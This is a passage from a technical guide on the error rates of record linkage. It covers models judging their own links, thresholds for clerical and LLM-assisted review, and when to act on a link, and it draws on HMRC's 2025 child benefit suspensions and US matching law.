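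On four benchmarks, between 96% and 99% of the links that the model approved were correct. With targets up to 90%, every dataset in the two benchmarks examined met its target. In one of those two benchmarks, 12 of the 50 datasets missed a target of 95%, and 27 missed a target of 98%. A user with new tables has no answer key, so they wouldn't know if the links had missed the target.

The checking costs at most $0.33 per dataset. On tables of 250,000 rows, Uber-Join cost about $1 in total and found 92% of the correct links. Having the model read every pair of rows, in blocks of 100 rows from each table, would have cost an estimated $97,000. But the guarantee covers only precision, so a run that finds few of the matches can still satisfy it.

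The benchmarks consist of the names of things and columns from web tables, not records about people. A model can use general knowledge to match "CHOP" to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, but not to determine whether two records for Maria Garcia with the same birth date belong to one woman.

### When a model grades its own links

In the main tests of Uber-Join, the same model wrote the join programs and judged their output. Such a check is weak evidence when the model's mistakes come from an assumption that it would repeat when checking. The agent that linked the living claimant to a dead woman assumed that she had moved, and it would probably assume so again if it were shown the pair.

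Suppose 5% of an agent's links are false, and when the agent reviews them, it approves all the correct links and four in five of the false ones. It will then estimate its precision at 99%, when the true figure is 95%. Reviewing a larger sample will narrow the confidence interval around 99% without correcting the error.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on the share of links that are correct. If it approves every correct link and 10% of false ones, 98% of its approvals are right when 80% of the links in a batch are correct, but only 71% are right when 20% of the links are correct.

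Using a different model as the judge helps if the two models make different mistakes. But if both are given the same names and dates, and no count of how many people share them, they may well reach the same wrong answer. A better check uses evidence that the agent didn't have, such as a full Social Security number or a phone call to the claimant. A few hundred such checks would also show how often the judge approves false links, and the office could then correct the judge's figures.

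### New sources need new estimates

An error rate applies only to the pair of files it was measured on, because precision depends on the base rate and the size of the files. Suppose the office tests its death check and finds 190 correct links and about 10 false ones, so about 5% are false.

The agent then applies the same rule to a bankruptcy register that is ten times as long and lists only 20 of the claimants. It makes 19 correct links and about 100 false ones, so 84% of its links are wrong.

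In practice, the quality of the records would change too. The new register might give an age instead of a birth date, or come from an office that spells foreign names differently. Recall measured on the old files would then be wrong as well.

The staff of a conventional linkage project can estimate the error rate once and publish it, but an agent may join a new pair of files for every question. Each *DSABench* task provides about 66 databases, which make 2,145 possible pairs. Checking 300 links for every pair would take more than 640,000 reviews.

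A more realistic plan is to measure the error rate for the pairs of sources that agents join most often. For other pairs, the agent can run the automatic tests each time, shifting birth dates to count accidental links and planting records to measure recall. If it can't run those tests, it should report the error rate as unknown rather than use a figure from another pair of files.

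## Which pairs to send to clerical review

An error rate describes a whole set of links, but the benefits office also has to decide what to do with each doubtful pair. It can accept the link, reject it, or pay someone to look at the two records.

### The three-way rule

Fellegi and Sunter's rule links pairs above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and leaves the rest for review. To find the thresholds, the office first sets two limits: the largest share of non-matches it is willing to link, and the largest share of matches it is willing to reject. It then works through the possible patterns of agreement:

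1. List the patterns from the highest match weight to the lowest.
2. Starting at the top, link each pattern until the next one would break the limit on non-matches linked.
3. Starting at the bottom, reject each pattern until the next one would break the limit on matches rejected.
4. Review whatever is left.

Suppose the office compares surname, first name, birth year, day and month of birth, and postcode, using the values of m and u given earlier. It will tolerate one false link among its 10 billion non-matching pairs and will reject up to 6% of the matches. About 135 pairs agree on postcode and at least three of the other four fields. These are above the upper threshold, and practically all are matches. The next highest pairs agree on full name and birth date but have different postcodes. There are about 58 of these, including 55 matches, and linking them all would add three or four false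 links, so they go to review. The remaining patterns contain only about 5% of the matches, so the office rejects them.

The living claimant who shares a name and birth date with a dead woman is in one of those 58 pairs.

For fixed limits on error rates, this procedure leaves the fewest pairs to review, because linking pairs with the highest-weight patterns yields the most true matches per expected false link.

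Fellegi and Sunter's proof assumes that the office knows m and u, and that each pair can be decided from its own pattern of agreement. Sadinle objects to the second assumption, because linking a death to one claimant rules out linking it to another. He also tested the rule on simulated files of 500 records each, with only 50 people in common, estimating m and u by EM. Precision was very low, and adding a review band barely improved it, even with a limit of 0.25% on the share of non-matches linked. In files of that size, this limit allows about 625 false links.

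The rule also leaves out the cost of a review and the chance that the reviewer gets it wrong. It minimizes the number of pairs sent to review, which may not minimize the office's costs.

### Thresholds from costs

Suppose instead that the office puts a cost on each outcome. A missed link costs 1, a false link costs 10 and a review costs 0.2. The numbers are invented, and real ones would depend on what the office does with a link. For a pair with match probability *p*, the expected costs are:

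| Decision | Expected cost | Cost at *p* = 0.94 |
|---|---|---|
| Link | 10 × (1 − *p*) | 0.60 |
| Reject | 1 × *p* | 0.94 |
| Review, if reviewers are always right | 0.2 | 0.20 |

Review has a lower expected loss than rejection when the match probability *p* is above 0.20. It has a lower expected loss than linking when 10 × (1 − *p*) is above 0.2, which means *p* is below 0.98. So the office should review pairs with *p* between 0.20 and 0.98. For the 58 pairs in the example, the expected loss is about 34 if the office links them all, 55 if it rejects them all, and 12 if it reviews them all.

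Now suppose reviewers make the wrong decision 5% of the time, for matches and non-matches alike. The cost of a review becomes:

0.2 + 0.05 × [*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 10] = 0.7 − 0.45*p*

The cost of review equals the cost of rejecting when 0.7 − 0.45*p* = *p*, so the lower threshold is 0.7 ÷ 1.45, or 0.48. It equals the cost of linking when 0.7 − 0.45*p* = 10 − 10*p*, so the upper threshold is 9.3 ÷ 9.55, or 0.97.

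The lower threshold moves much further because most pairs near it are non-matches, and a reviewer who wrongly approves one does ten times the damage of a missed link. Suppose 100 pairs each have a match probability of 0.20. Rejecting them all misses 20 matches, for a loss of 20. Reviewing them uses staff time worth 20. The reviewers also approve 4 of the 80 non-matches, which adds 40, and miss one match, which adds 1, for a total loss of 61.

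For other costs, let *F* be the cost of a false link, *M* of a missed link and *R* of a review, and let *e* be the reviewers' error rate:

lower threshold = (*R* + *eF*) ÷ (*eF* + (1 − *e*)*M*)

upper threshold = ((1 − *e*)*F* − *R*) ÷ ((1 − *e*)*F* + *eM*)

The test by Lam and colleagues, with its 478,307 candidate pairs in ten groups, gives a rough idea of the effect on workload. If the true share of matches in a group is the match probability of every pair in it, the office's costs lead to these workloads:

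| Reviewers' error rate | Match probabilities to review | Pairs to review |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 to 0.98 | 199,755 |
| 5% | 0.48 to 0.97 | 151,954 |
| 20% | 0.79 to 0.95 | 46,281 |
| 40% | None | 0 |

If reviewers' error rate rises from zero to 5%, the review workload falls by about a quarter. Above an error rate of about 39%, review is never worthwhile. *Optimizing Patient Record Linkage in a Master Patient Index Using Machine Learning* similarly suggests that, for hospital records, it may be better to send reviewers fewer possible links and accept some missed matches, because reviewers make errors and false links are damaging.

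All of this needs calibrated probabilities, which the linkage model that Lam and colleagues used didn't produce. An office that applied the 0.20 threshold to that model's probabilities would reject all 53,107 pairs in the sixth group, including about 38,000 matches, without clerical review.

If the office can't review the whole band, reviewing the pairs near 0.91 first saves the most at these costs, because linking and rejecting are equally expensive there. With a 5% error rate, reviewing a pair at 0.91 saves 0.62. Reviewing a pair at 0.50, where the model is least sure, saves only 0.025 compared with rejecting it.

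### How often reviewers are wrong

Dharmawimala, Christen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diversity of record pairs and mental models in clerical review* that surprisingly little research exists on how to do clerical review well. Most of the evidence concerns how often reviewers disagree.

The largest of these studies, *Manual Evaluation of Record Linkage Algorithm Performance in Four Real-World Datasets*, used health records from Indiana, with 15,000 to 16,500 pairs per dataset. Two trained reviewers independently judged each pair, and a third settled any disagreement. The two disagreed on 1.8% to 13.6% of pairs, depending on the dataset. One reviewer is wrong in each disagreement, so their average error rate was at least half of that, 0.9% to 6.8%. It could be higher, since both may make the same mistake. An assumed error rate of 5% is therefore reasonable, but may be too low for the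 hardest pairs.

The 13.6% came from linking patients to a national death file, a task very similar to the benefits office's. The death file was fairly complete, but it had fewer fields to compare. One reviewer also disagreed with colleagues on 59% of the pairs in that dataset, which must have raised the figure. The researchers suggest that this person may have clicked the wrong button or been very reluctant to call any pair a match. Nobody would have noticed the problem if only one person had reviewed each pair.

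Reviewers can also differ in how readily they accept a match. In *Enhancing Patient Identification Accuracy in Shared Child Health Records*, three reviewers checked 5,740 potential matches from Laos and accepted 3,409, 3,311 and 3,240 of them. The agreed set contained 3,191 matches.

Dharmawimala and colleagues studied what reviewers base their decisions on. They drew difficult pairs from a large public population database, in samples of 100 matches and 100 non-matches. Some samples had more varied patterns of similarity than others, and some gave the reviewer more fields. The six researchers judged all the samples without knowing which pairs were matches. The choice of fields mattered more than the variety of patterns. The reviewers also seemed to work from a mental model of what a match or a non-match looks like.

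Six linkage researchers are not a typical review team, but if clerks also rely on mental models, those models will fit some names better than others. A reviewer who expects a woman to have one surname may reject a correct link to a woman who uses several. Gupta, Kasthurirathne and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for a consistent and reproducible evaluation of manual review*, recommend reporting reviewers' cultural backgrounds for this reason, along with their training and how often they disagree.

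The finding about fields suggests that reviewers need information the model didn't use. If the office gives a reviewer one of its 58 pairs with only the names, birth dates and postcodes that the model already used, the reviewer can't do much better than guess that the woman moved. A middle name or a previous address could show whether both records are hers. The date of her last interview at the office could too, if it was after the date of death.

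Seeing the fields separately can help a reviewer even without new data. In *Multi-Layer Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage with Clerical Review based on gradual information disclosure*, Rohde, Christen and colleagues give an example of two pairs with the same overall similarity of 0.82. One pair links Paula Smith to Paul Smith, with different birth dates. The other links two records named Peter Cohen, with the same birth date but different cities. A person comparing the fields would probably reject the Smith pair and accept the Cohen pair, assuming that Cohen had moved.

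Clerical review adds much more in some projects than in others. *Privacy-by-design*, by Kum, Ragan and colleagues, describes two projects in which the program left 303 and 187 uncertain pairs for people to judge. Reviewers worked independently, then discussed the pairs they disagreed on. They confirmed 77% of the uncertain pairs in one project and 45% in the other. The software hid each value until someone clicked on it, and reviewers needed only about 30% of the available identifying information.

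### When the reviewer can see the machine's answer

A review screen often shows the program's score or proposed decision, which can influence the reviewer. The clearest evidence comes from face matching. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, asked 376 volunteers to rate whether two photographs showed the same person, on a seven-point scale from "absolutely certain" they were different people to "absolutely certain" they were the same. Some volunteers first read a label giving a decision supposedly made by a computer or another person. Each pair carried the label "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the other half.

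The labels shifted the ratings by a full step on the scale. Volunteers trusted computers more than people to identify someone, yet the labels had the same effect whichever source they named. Volunteers who saw a label could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as those who saw none, so they were still looking at the faces, but the labels changed how much similarity they needed before calling two faces the same. In a follow-up, Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* that the algorithm's decision had more influence when masks made the faces harder to compare.

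Professional clerks may be less suggestible than volunteers looking at photographs of strangers. Gupta and colleagues cite studies in which human reviewers rejected 15% to 37% of an algorithm's links, so reviewers do overrule algorithms. But deference is hard to detect from an overall error rate. A reviewer who approved all 58 of the office's pairs without reading them would be right 94% of the time but catch none of the false links.

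In a *blind* review, the reviewer doesn't know the program's score or decision. Neither can influence the reviewer's verdict, so the office can treat it as separate evidence. Not all reviews are blind. In *Record linkage under suboptimal conditions for data-intensive evaluation of primary care*, a study from Rio de Janeiro, the people checking the quality of the links knew how each pair had been classified and could agree or disagree. To check for carelessness, the office can mix in some pairs whose answers it already knows, including non-matches that look like matches.

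Reviewers who are blinded to the program's assessment of a pair should still see how common the names are. The software that Kum and colleagues tested shows the frequency of each first and last name next to the record, which doesn't reveal that assessment.

### Language models as reviewers

Some files have too many pairs for people to review. In a Brazilian study, *Evaluation of record linkage of two large administrative databases*, staff inspected every pair with a match weight between 16 and 21. This added 37 links and raised recall to 83.7%, but the researchers doubted that anyone could do the same for the country's 3 million births a year.

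Hanan Ather of Statistics Canada proposes giving some of this work to a language model. In *LLM-Assisted Record Linkage* (2025), a conventional program first calculates a match probability for each pair. A language model then answers yes or no for the uncertain pairs only, and Bayes' theorem combines its answer with that probability. Pairs that are still uncertain go to a person.

The calculation needs the model's *sensitivity*, the share of matches it labels "yes", and its *specificity*, the share of non-matches it labels "no". Suppose these are 0.95 and 0.90, and the match probability before the model labels the pair is 0.5. Of 200 such pairs, 100 are matches, and the model labels 95 of them "yes". It also labels 10 of the 100 non-matches "yes". A pair labeled "yes" therefore has a match probability of 95 ÷ 105, or 0.905, and a pair labeled "no" has a match probability of 5 ÷ 95, or 0.053.

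At the benefits office's costs, a probability of 0.905 is still in the review band. After a yes, the office could link a pair without human review only if the pair's probability was already about 0.80 or more, while after a no it could reject any pair that started below 0.94.

Ather tested the method on 1,000 pairs of Canadian business records, using small open models that an agency can run on its own computers. The share of pairs with probabilities between 0.35 and 0.85 fell from 44.8% to 21.5%. That would roughly halve the number of pairs for people to review, but it isn't evidence that the new probabilities are right. Any verdict that the formula treats as reliable pushes probabilities away from the middle, even when it is wrong.

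The formula is correct only if the model's answer adds new evidence, which means its sensitivity and specificity must hold among pairs with the same pattern of agreement. They may not hold if the model is given only the fields already used to calculate the match probability. The office's 58 pairs with a probability of 0.94 all have a matching name and birth date but different postcodes, so the model will probably give all or nearly all of them the same answer. If it answers yes every time, the formula raises every probability to 0.993 and the office links all 58 pairs. But three or four of the pairs are still records of different people, so the correct probability is still 0.94. The model's specificity of 0.90 came from a mixture of easy and hard non-matches, and on these non-matches it would be zero.

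A second yes from the same model, given the same two records, adds almost no evidence. In the example that started at 0.5, two yeses would raise the probability to 0.989 only if they were independent.

In practice a language model usually falls between these extremes. It can get new evidence from details that field-by-field comparison discards, such as a nickname, an abbreviation or a remark in a case note. Suppose its sensitivity is 0.80 and its specificity 0.60 on the pairs that started at 0.5. Then a yes from the model raises the probability of a match to 0.67, not 0.905. Ather found that the models made more errors on pairs near 0.5, which is a reason to measure both rates on the uncertain pairs alone.

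Even so, there is a good case for using these models as reviewers. In Ather's test, the largest model took about three seconds per pair on a graphics processor. With fixed settings, it gives the same answer to the same pair every time, and the office can log every question and answer. It won't mislabel a whole dataset by clicking the wrong button, as a person might, but if it misreads a kind of name, it will do so in every record that has one.

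A language model may also make different mistakes from the program it is checking. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (2026) compared language models with a rule-based system on a large collection of record pairs. The rule-based system linked too many pairs, while the language models mostly failed on names written in different scripts and on small differences in dates or identifiers. A model could therefore help catch a rule-based system's false links, but the office shouldn't rely on it to decide whether two records match when the day and month are swapped.

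The office should measure the model's error rates on labelled pairs from its own review band, give the model evidence that the linkage program didn't have, and send any pairs that remain uncertain to a person. It should also be able to undo the model's decisions. Rohde and colleagues built a system in which a program reviews uncertain pairs before a person does, and each batch of human answers updates the program and can change its earlier decisions. They designed it assuming that human answers contain errors too.

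### Leaving a pair unresolved

Some pairs stay uncertain after every available review, and an agent working at night may have no reviewer at all. Sadinle's method lets the agent leave such cases undecided. It considers each record rather than each pair, and looks for the record in the other file, if any, that matches. It sets a penalty for each of four outcomes: leaving the record unresolved, missing a match, linking a record that has no match, and linking a record to the wrong person when its real match is elsewhere in the other file.

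With the office's costs of 0.2, 1 and 10 for the first three, the method links a record only if its best candidate has a probability above 0.98. It declares no match if the probability of no match is above 0.80, and leaves everything else unresolved. These thresholds are the same as before, but the fourth cost can make linking stricter, because linking a claimant to the wrong death also means missing the right one. If that error costs 20, the threshold for linking rises from 0.98 by the probability that the match is some other record. A candidate at 0.985 with a rival at 0.01 would then need 0.99, so the claimant stays unresolved.

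Sadinle applied this to two lists of civilians killed in El Salvador's civil war, with 4,420 and 1,324 names. Members of some families were killed on the same day in the same place, so their records differ only in the first name. He set the penalty for leaving a record unresolved at a tenth of the penalty for a missed link. The method linked 136 of the 1,324 records, found no match for 1,019 and left 169 unresolved. The final number of links could be from 136 to 305, depending on what a reviewer decides about the unresolved records.

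When Sadinle made the method decide every case, it produced 187 links. The same model estimated that the lists had about 241 people in common, with a 90% interval from 227 to 256. The figures differ because a record can have three candidates with a probability of 0.3 each. The probability that it has a match is then 0.9, but no single candidate is likely enough to link. An agent that only needs a total can therefore use the probabilities without deciding individual cases.

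If an agent can't determine whether two records match, it should save the candidates and their probabilities and give the pair a separate status, "unresolved", instead of "linked" or "not linked". It shouldn't use an unresolved record to search for further records about the person, except to look for evidence that would settle the match.

For the death check, the agent would report 135 links and 58 unresolved pairs, about 55 of which are probably deaths. It should list the 58 pairs separately and say what evidence would resolve each one. For the living claimant, that could be a record of an interview she attended after the other woman died.

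## How sure to be before acting on a link

Suppose an AI agent tells a benefits office that there is a 98% chance that a claimant's file and a register entry are about the same person. Before deciding whether to stop her payments, the office also needs to know how likely the entry is to be correct, and how much harm it would do to stop the payments wrongly or to continue them wrongly.

### From the link to the conclusion

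A match probability is the probability that two records refer to the same person, but the office's decision depends on whether that person has died. In the running example, a correct link is enough to establish this, because the register lists only people who have died. Real death files also list some living people by mistake, under their own details. An agent can correctly link a living woman to such an entry with near certainty and still wrongly conclude that she is dead.

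The chance that the claimant is dead is therefore a product:

P(dead) = P(match) × P(entry is correct, given a match)

With a match probability of 0.98 and a 0.95 chance that the entry is correct, this gives 0.931. (Strictly, the office should add the chance that the link is false and the claimant has died anyway, but with 2% of claimants dead that is less than 0.001.)

The 0.95 is invented, and it is too low for a good death file. At the Social Security Administration's error rate of about 0.2%, the product would be 0.978, and the link would be less certain than the death record.

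Other conclusions depend on more than the link and the entry. Suppose a claimant's linked tax entry shows a job, and the agent wants to report that she is hiding it. The link may be 98% likely to be right, and the entry 99% likely to have been accurate when the employer filed it. But perhaps there is only a 90% chance that she still has the job, and a 95% chance that she hasn't already declared it to another part of the office. Multiplying these gives an 83% chance that the conclusion is right. As with a chain of joins, each probability has to be calculated given that everything before it is true.

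### The threshold for acting

Let *p* be the probability that the conclusion is true, *C* the cost of acting when it is false, and *D* the cost of not acting when it is true. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *C* and not acting costs *p* × *D*. Acting is the cheaper choice when

(1 − p) × C < p × D

which rearranges to

p > C ÷ (C + D)

Suppose stopping a living claimant's payments does 1,000 worth of harm, counting her missed rent, her bank charges and the staff time to correct the mistake. Failing to stop a dead claimant's payments costs 50, the amount the office pays out before its next check and can't recover from the estate. The threshold is then 1,000 ÷ 1,050, or 0.952.

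| Evidence | Probability used | Cost of stopping payment | Cost of continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match probability only | 0.98 | 20 | 49 |
| Match probability × 0.95 for the entry | 0.931 | 69 | 47 |
| Same, but the addresses differ | 0.893 | 107 | 45 |

An agent will stop the payment if it treats the match probability as the probability that the claimant is dead, but not if it also accounts for the chance that the register entry is wrong. The last row shows the living claimant who shares a name and birth date with a dead woman. Her match probability was only 0.94, so she would have kept her payments even if the register were perfect.

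In this example, more evidence about identity can't change the decision. If the agent found that the middle names and old addresses also agreed, the match probability might rise to 0.999, but the probability that she is dead would be only 0.949. Even a certain link would leave that probability at 0.95, just under the threshold. The agent has to check the death itself, for instance by looking for a death certificate or for any contact with the claimant after the date of death.

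The threshold is also valid only if the agent's probabilities are calibrated. If only 94% of the links that the agent rates at 98% are true matches, such a link fails the test even if the register contains no errors.

The costs are harder to estimate than the probabilities, and changing them can change the decision. If *C* is 500, the threshold drops to 0.909 and the office should stop the payment at a probability of 0.931. If *C* is 2,000, the threshold rises to 0.976. The threshold also depends on whose costs the office counts. Most of *C* falls on the claimant, and all of *D* falls on the office. If the office counts only the roughly 20 it spends on restoring a payment, the threshold falls to 0.29, and the office will stop payments to some people who are more likely than not to be alive.

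*D* depends on what happens if the office doesn't act now. The office can write to the claimant and decide next month, so that is nearly always the right alternative to compare with acting now. If the only alternative were to keep paying a dead claimant for years, *D* might be 5,000 and the threshold 0.17, but using that comparison usually makes quick action look better than it is.

### Asking first

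Suppose sending a letter causes a loss of 10, including the claimant's trouble in answering it, and waiting for the answer adds another 10 if she is dead. If the answer always settles the matter, the average loss from asking is 10 + 10*p*, where *p* is the probability that she is dead. At *p* = 0.931 that is about 19, far less than the loss from stopping the payment (69) or doing nothing (47).

Asking is better than doing nothing when *p* is above 0.25, and better than stopping the payment when *p* is below 0.980. Being able to ask therefore raises the threshold for stopping from 0.952 to 0.980. Even with a perfectly reliable register, the 98% link would be a borderline case.

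Dead claimants don't answer letters, so a missing reply is evidence of death. The strength of that evidence depends on how many living claimants also fail to reply. If one in four doesn't, a missing reply multiplies the odds of death by four. That raises the probability of death from 93.1% to 98.2%, which is enough to suspend the payment. If the office had started at 50%, the same missing reply would raise it only to 80%. Treating everyone who doesn't reply as dead ignores this difference in starting probability.

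The warning letter should go to the address the claimant gave the office. If an agent has replaced that address with one from a falsely linked record, it will send the letter to a stranger's house and then count the claimant's failure to reply against her.

Between a letter and a final decision there are several intermediate steps, and the office can arrange them by how easily it could undo each one:

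| Step | What happens to a living claimant | What the office can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Gather more evidence | Nothing she would notice | Nothing to undo |
| Ask her | She has to answer a question | It closes the enquiry |
| Give notice of suspension | She has to send proof by a date | It withdraws the notice |
| Suspend payment | She has no money for the rent | It can pay the arrears, but not reverse an eviction or a missed meal |
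| Terminate the claim | She has to appeal or claim again, and may get a bill for past payments | It can reverse the decision, often after months |

*C* increases down the table, so the office should be surer before taking the later steps. If terminating a living claimant's claim does 3,000 worth of harm and *D* is still 50, the threshold is 0.984. An agent could reasonably take the first step on its own for any plausible link, and it could also draft the letters. The steps in the last two rows need a higher probability. They also need a person who has looked at the evidence for both the link and the death, given how little anyone knows about the calibration of agents on personal records.

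A suspension isn't fully reversible for someone without savings, even if the office later restores the payment in full, because they may have to go six weeks without money they need.

### The child benefit suspensions

HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK's tax authority, faced this decision on a large scale in 2025. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families. Claimants who move abroad generally stop being eligible, but HMRC may hear nothing from a family between the first claim for a baby and the child's sixteenth birthday, so it can go on paying for years after they leave. The National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament, describes in *HMRC’s use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) how HMRC tried to find these families by matching claimants to Home Office travel records.

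The case shows what happens when an office acts on a link between databases without asking how likely its conclusion is. Most of the trouble came from travel records that were missing or misleading about the right person, rather than from mistaken identity. The audit describes no AI agent, and HMRC told the auditors that its staff, not an automated system, decided to open enquiries and suspend payments.

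In a 2024 pilot, HMRC sent the Home Office the names, birth dates, addresses and National Insurance numbers of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office compared them with airline passenger data and returned 4,262 who seemed to have been out of the country for 12 weeks or longer. Experienced staff then looked up each of them in the payroll tax system and dropped those evidently still working in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches. Other checks removed a few more. HMRC opened enquiries into the remaining 3,656, suspended their payments at once, and asked for proof of residence. It found 61% of them ineligible.

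That was a better rate than HMRC got from its other child benefit checks, and in August 2025 it began a much larger rollout. By then it had moved the employment check to the end of the process, after the suspension, because the experienced staff weren't available and it thought the check too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The travel data also covered the last five years instead of the last 12 months, which nobody had planned. HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had started, because the share of claimants who matched was about the same as before.

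By October HMRC had opened enquiries into 23,794 claimants and suspended all their payments immediately. In the busiest week it opened more than 5,000 enquiries. It also sent travellers to most European countries a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions, which it had not tested.

The auditors compared the two stages using every match that HMRC investigated, including those that the employment check removed:

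| | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Period of travel data | 12 months | 5 years |
| Employment check | Before suspension | After suspension |
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Removed by the employment check | 13% | 22% |
| Confirmed eligible in other ways | 34% | 37% |
| Confirmed ineligible | 54% | 38% |

Moving the employment check can't explain the fall from 54% to 38%, because both columns include the people the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to a later decision to let claimants confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, and the auditors agree that this probably lowered the standard of proof. The longer period of travel data may also have contributed, since it brought in families whose child was born after the absence. Neither percentage measures exactly how many people were living abroad. Some people who confirmed by phone may not have been entitled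 to payments, and some who lost their payments because they never replied may have been entitled to them.

Moving the check stopped the payments of thousands of people whom HMRC could have cleared beforehand. When HMRC brought back a simplified version of the check at the end of October, it restored 5,327 payments automatically.

#### Why the travel data misled

The Home Office data came mainly from the passenger details that airlines submit before departure, so they recorded plans to travel. A family that cancelled a trip at the last minute could appear to have left and never returned. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* reports that one woman missed her flight because she was in intensive care with sepsis, and another because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate. The data also covered only flights, so someone who flew out and came home by ferry seemed never to have returned.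 People in Northern Ireland often fly home to Dublin and drive across the border, where nobody records their return.

In all these cases, the error could occur even if the link were correct. HMRC matched the right claimant to the right booking, but wrongly concluded that someone who had booked a flight out, with no flight back, lived abroad. A better matching algorithm would not have prevented these errors.

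False links probably played some part. The auditors list "incorrect or misattributed travel records" among the problems but don't say how many there were. The Detail found a single mother in East Yorkshire whose payments stopped because she had supposedly moved to Spain, though she had no passport and had never been there. Somebody else's journey may have ended up on her record, but she suspected identity theft. She had ignored HMRC's letter because she thought it was a scam, so a failure to reply is not strong evidence that someone has moved abroad.

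#### Whether to suspend at once

The threshold gives a way to judge the decision to suspend first and ask afterwards. The alternative was to ask first and wait a month, so *D* is one more month of child benefit for a family that isn't entitled to it, or about £117 for one child at 2026–27 rates. If 39% of the matches are ineligible, suspending at once is the better choice only if it does less than about £75 of harm to a family that is entitled. If 61% are ineligible, as in the pilot, the limit is about £183. Both limits are on the high side, because HMRC can try to recover overpayments.

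A family that loses its child benefit without warning and has to gather bank statements, a doctor's letter, a school letter and old plane tickets might well value the harm at more than £75. In its assessment before the rollout, HMRC mentioned only a "small additional administrational burden".

The case for suspending at once was much weaker for some families. HMRC's chief executive later told Parliament's Treasury Committee in a letter that 744 of the 826 claimants in Northern Ireland whom HMRC investigated were eligible (Marks, 2026). With only 10% ineligible, suspending at once makes sense only if it does less than about £13 of harm. The travel data were nearly worthless for this group, which could not be seen from the 39% average, but HMRC could have predicted it from the land border.

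HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, or more than £6,000 for each ineligible claimant. Most of the saving comes from ending payments that could otherwise have continued for years, and HMRC would have ended them only a month later if it had asked claimants first. The saving is therefore a reason to run the check, but very little reason to suspend payments before asking.

HMRC's performance measures also made the harm hard to see. HMRC counted the losses it prevented and the claims it found to be ineligible, but had no direct measure or target for how claimants fared. It couldn't tell the auditors how long families had waited for their payments to resume. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. That is about 22 pence for each of the roughly 14,400 eligible claimants in Marks's figures, so the compensation total doesn't reflect what the suspensions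 cost them.

(The National Audit Office puts the number of eligible claimants suspended without warning at "over 8000" in its summary. That appears to leave out the 5,327 whose payments resumed after the employment check.)

#### The redesign

HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October 2025 and restarted in March 2026 with a procedure much closer to the graded steps above. It now does the employment check first, then writes to the claimant, who has a month to reply before any suspension and another month before HMRC makes a decision. The travel data include ferries and the Channel Tunnel, and HMRC leaves out Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland. It asks for two kinds of evidence instead of four.

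It also started with only 50 new enquiries a week, while a separate team checked every case. This precaution is sensible when errors may have a common cause. A flaw such as the missing land border affects hundreds of people in the same way, so it is much better to find it in the first 50 cases than after 20,000. A pilot protects an office only while the office keeps using the procedure and data it tested.

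Marks reports that HMRC had opened almost 4,100 new enquiries by 27 July 2026 and closed about 650. Almost half of the closed enquiries were into people who were ineligible, compared with 39% in the first rollout. Doing the employment check first could account for all of this improvement. If the 5,327 people whom that check cleared are excluded from the first rollout, 49% of the rest were ineligible.

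The 650 closed cases may not be typical either. In the first rollout, only 8% of the cases closed by the end of November 2025 were ineligible, because eligible families answered quickly and HMRC took longer to decide that somebody wasn't entitled. By February the figure was 41%. The November figure made the travel data look far worse than they were.

HMRC projected savings of £366 million over five years, but Marks now expects less and is considering using a longer period of travel data again to make up some of the shortfall. This time, HMRC would check that the absence didn't come before the claim.

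### Legal duties to verify a match

Some laws already require an office to do part of this. They differ in whom they bind and in whether they require a check before harm occurs or offer a remedy afterward.

#### Government matching in the United States

The most direct rule is in the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988. It covers cases where a federal agency compares computer records with another federal, state or local agency to decide who is eligible for a federal benefit or to recover payments, as well as some uses of federal payroll records. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) describes the agency's two main duties. The agency must independently verify what the match produced before it suspends, reduces, ends or finally denies a payment. It must also tell the person what it found and give them 30 days to contest it, or a different period if the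 benefit programme's rules set one.

An agency can waive the verification only if its Data Integrity Board, a panel of senior officials, finds that the information is limited to the person's identity and the benefits the other agency paid her. The board must also have "a high degree of confidence" that the information is accurate. When Congress added this exception in 1990, a House committee explained that nobody should lose a benefit merely because of a "raw hit", and that there was "no general presumption" that information from a computer is correct.

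Verification here means checking the conclusion as well as the link. Even if two Social Security numbers match, the conclusion that someone has died may still be wrong if the death report is inaccurate.

Agencies normally have to sign a detailed matching agreement before they compare records. The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Waiver of Computer Matching Agreements for Do Not Pay* (2025) lifts that requirement for eligible checks through the Treasury's Do Not Pay service, from September 2025 to September 2029. Vought (2025), in *Preventing Improper Payments and Protecting Privacy Through Do Not Pay*, states that the waiver does not affect the duties to verify and give notice. Agencies that use the waiver must still sign a simpler data-sharing agreement that includes a procedure for verifying the results.

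The act has large gaps. It protects only citizens and permanent residents, and it doesn't cover matching for research and statistics, most tax administration, or some criminal investigations. Ortiz notes that it also doesn't apply to matches that involve nongovernment parties and their data. A lower court's finding of privacy violations doesn't necessarily stop a system either, as NPR's reporting on SAVE shows.

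#### Credit reports and background checks

The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires private companies that sell reports about people to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" and to investigate when someone disputes a report's contents. A landlord, lender or employer who turns a person down because of such a report must tell her so. An employer must also give her a copy before acting on it.

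The best-known case about a false link under this law is *TransUnion v. Ramirez*, which the Supreme Court decided in 2021. In 2011, a California car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car because his credit report flagged him as a potential match to a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion, which produced the report, had compared only first and last names, though checking his birth date would have distinguished him from the people on the list.

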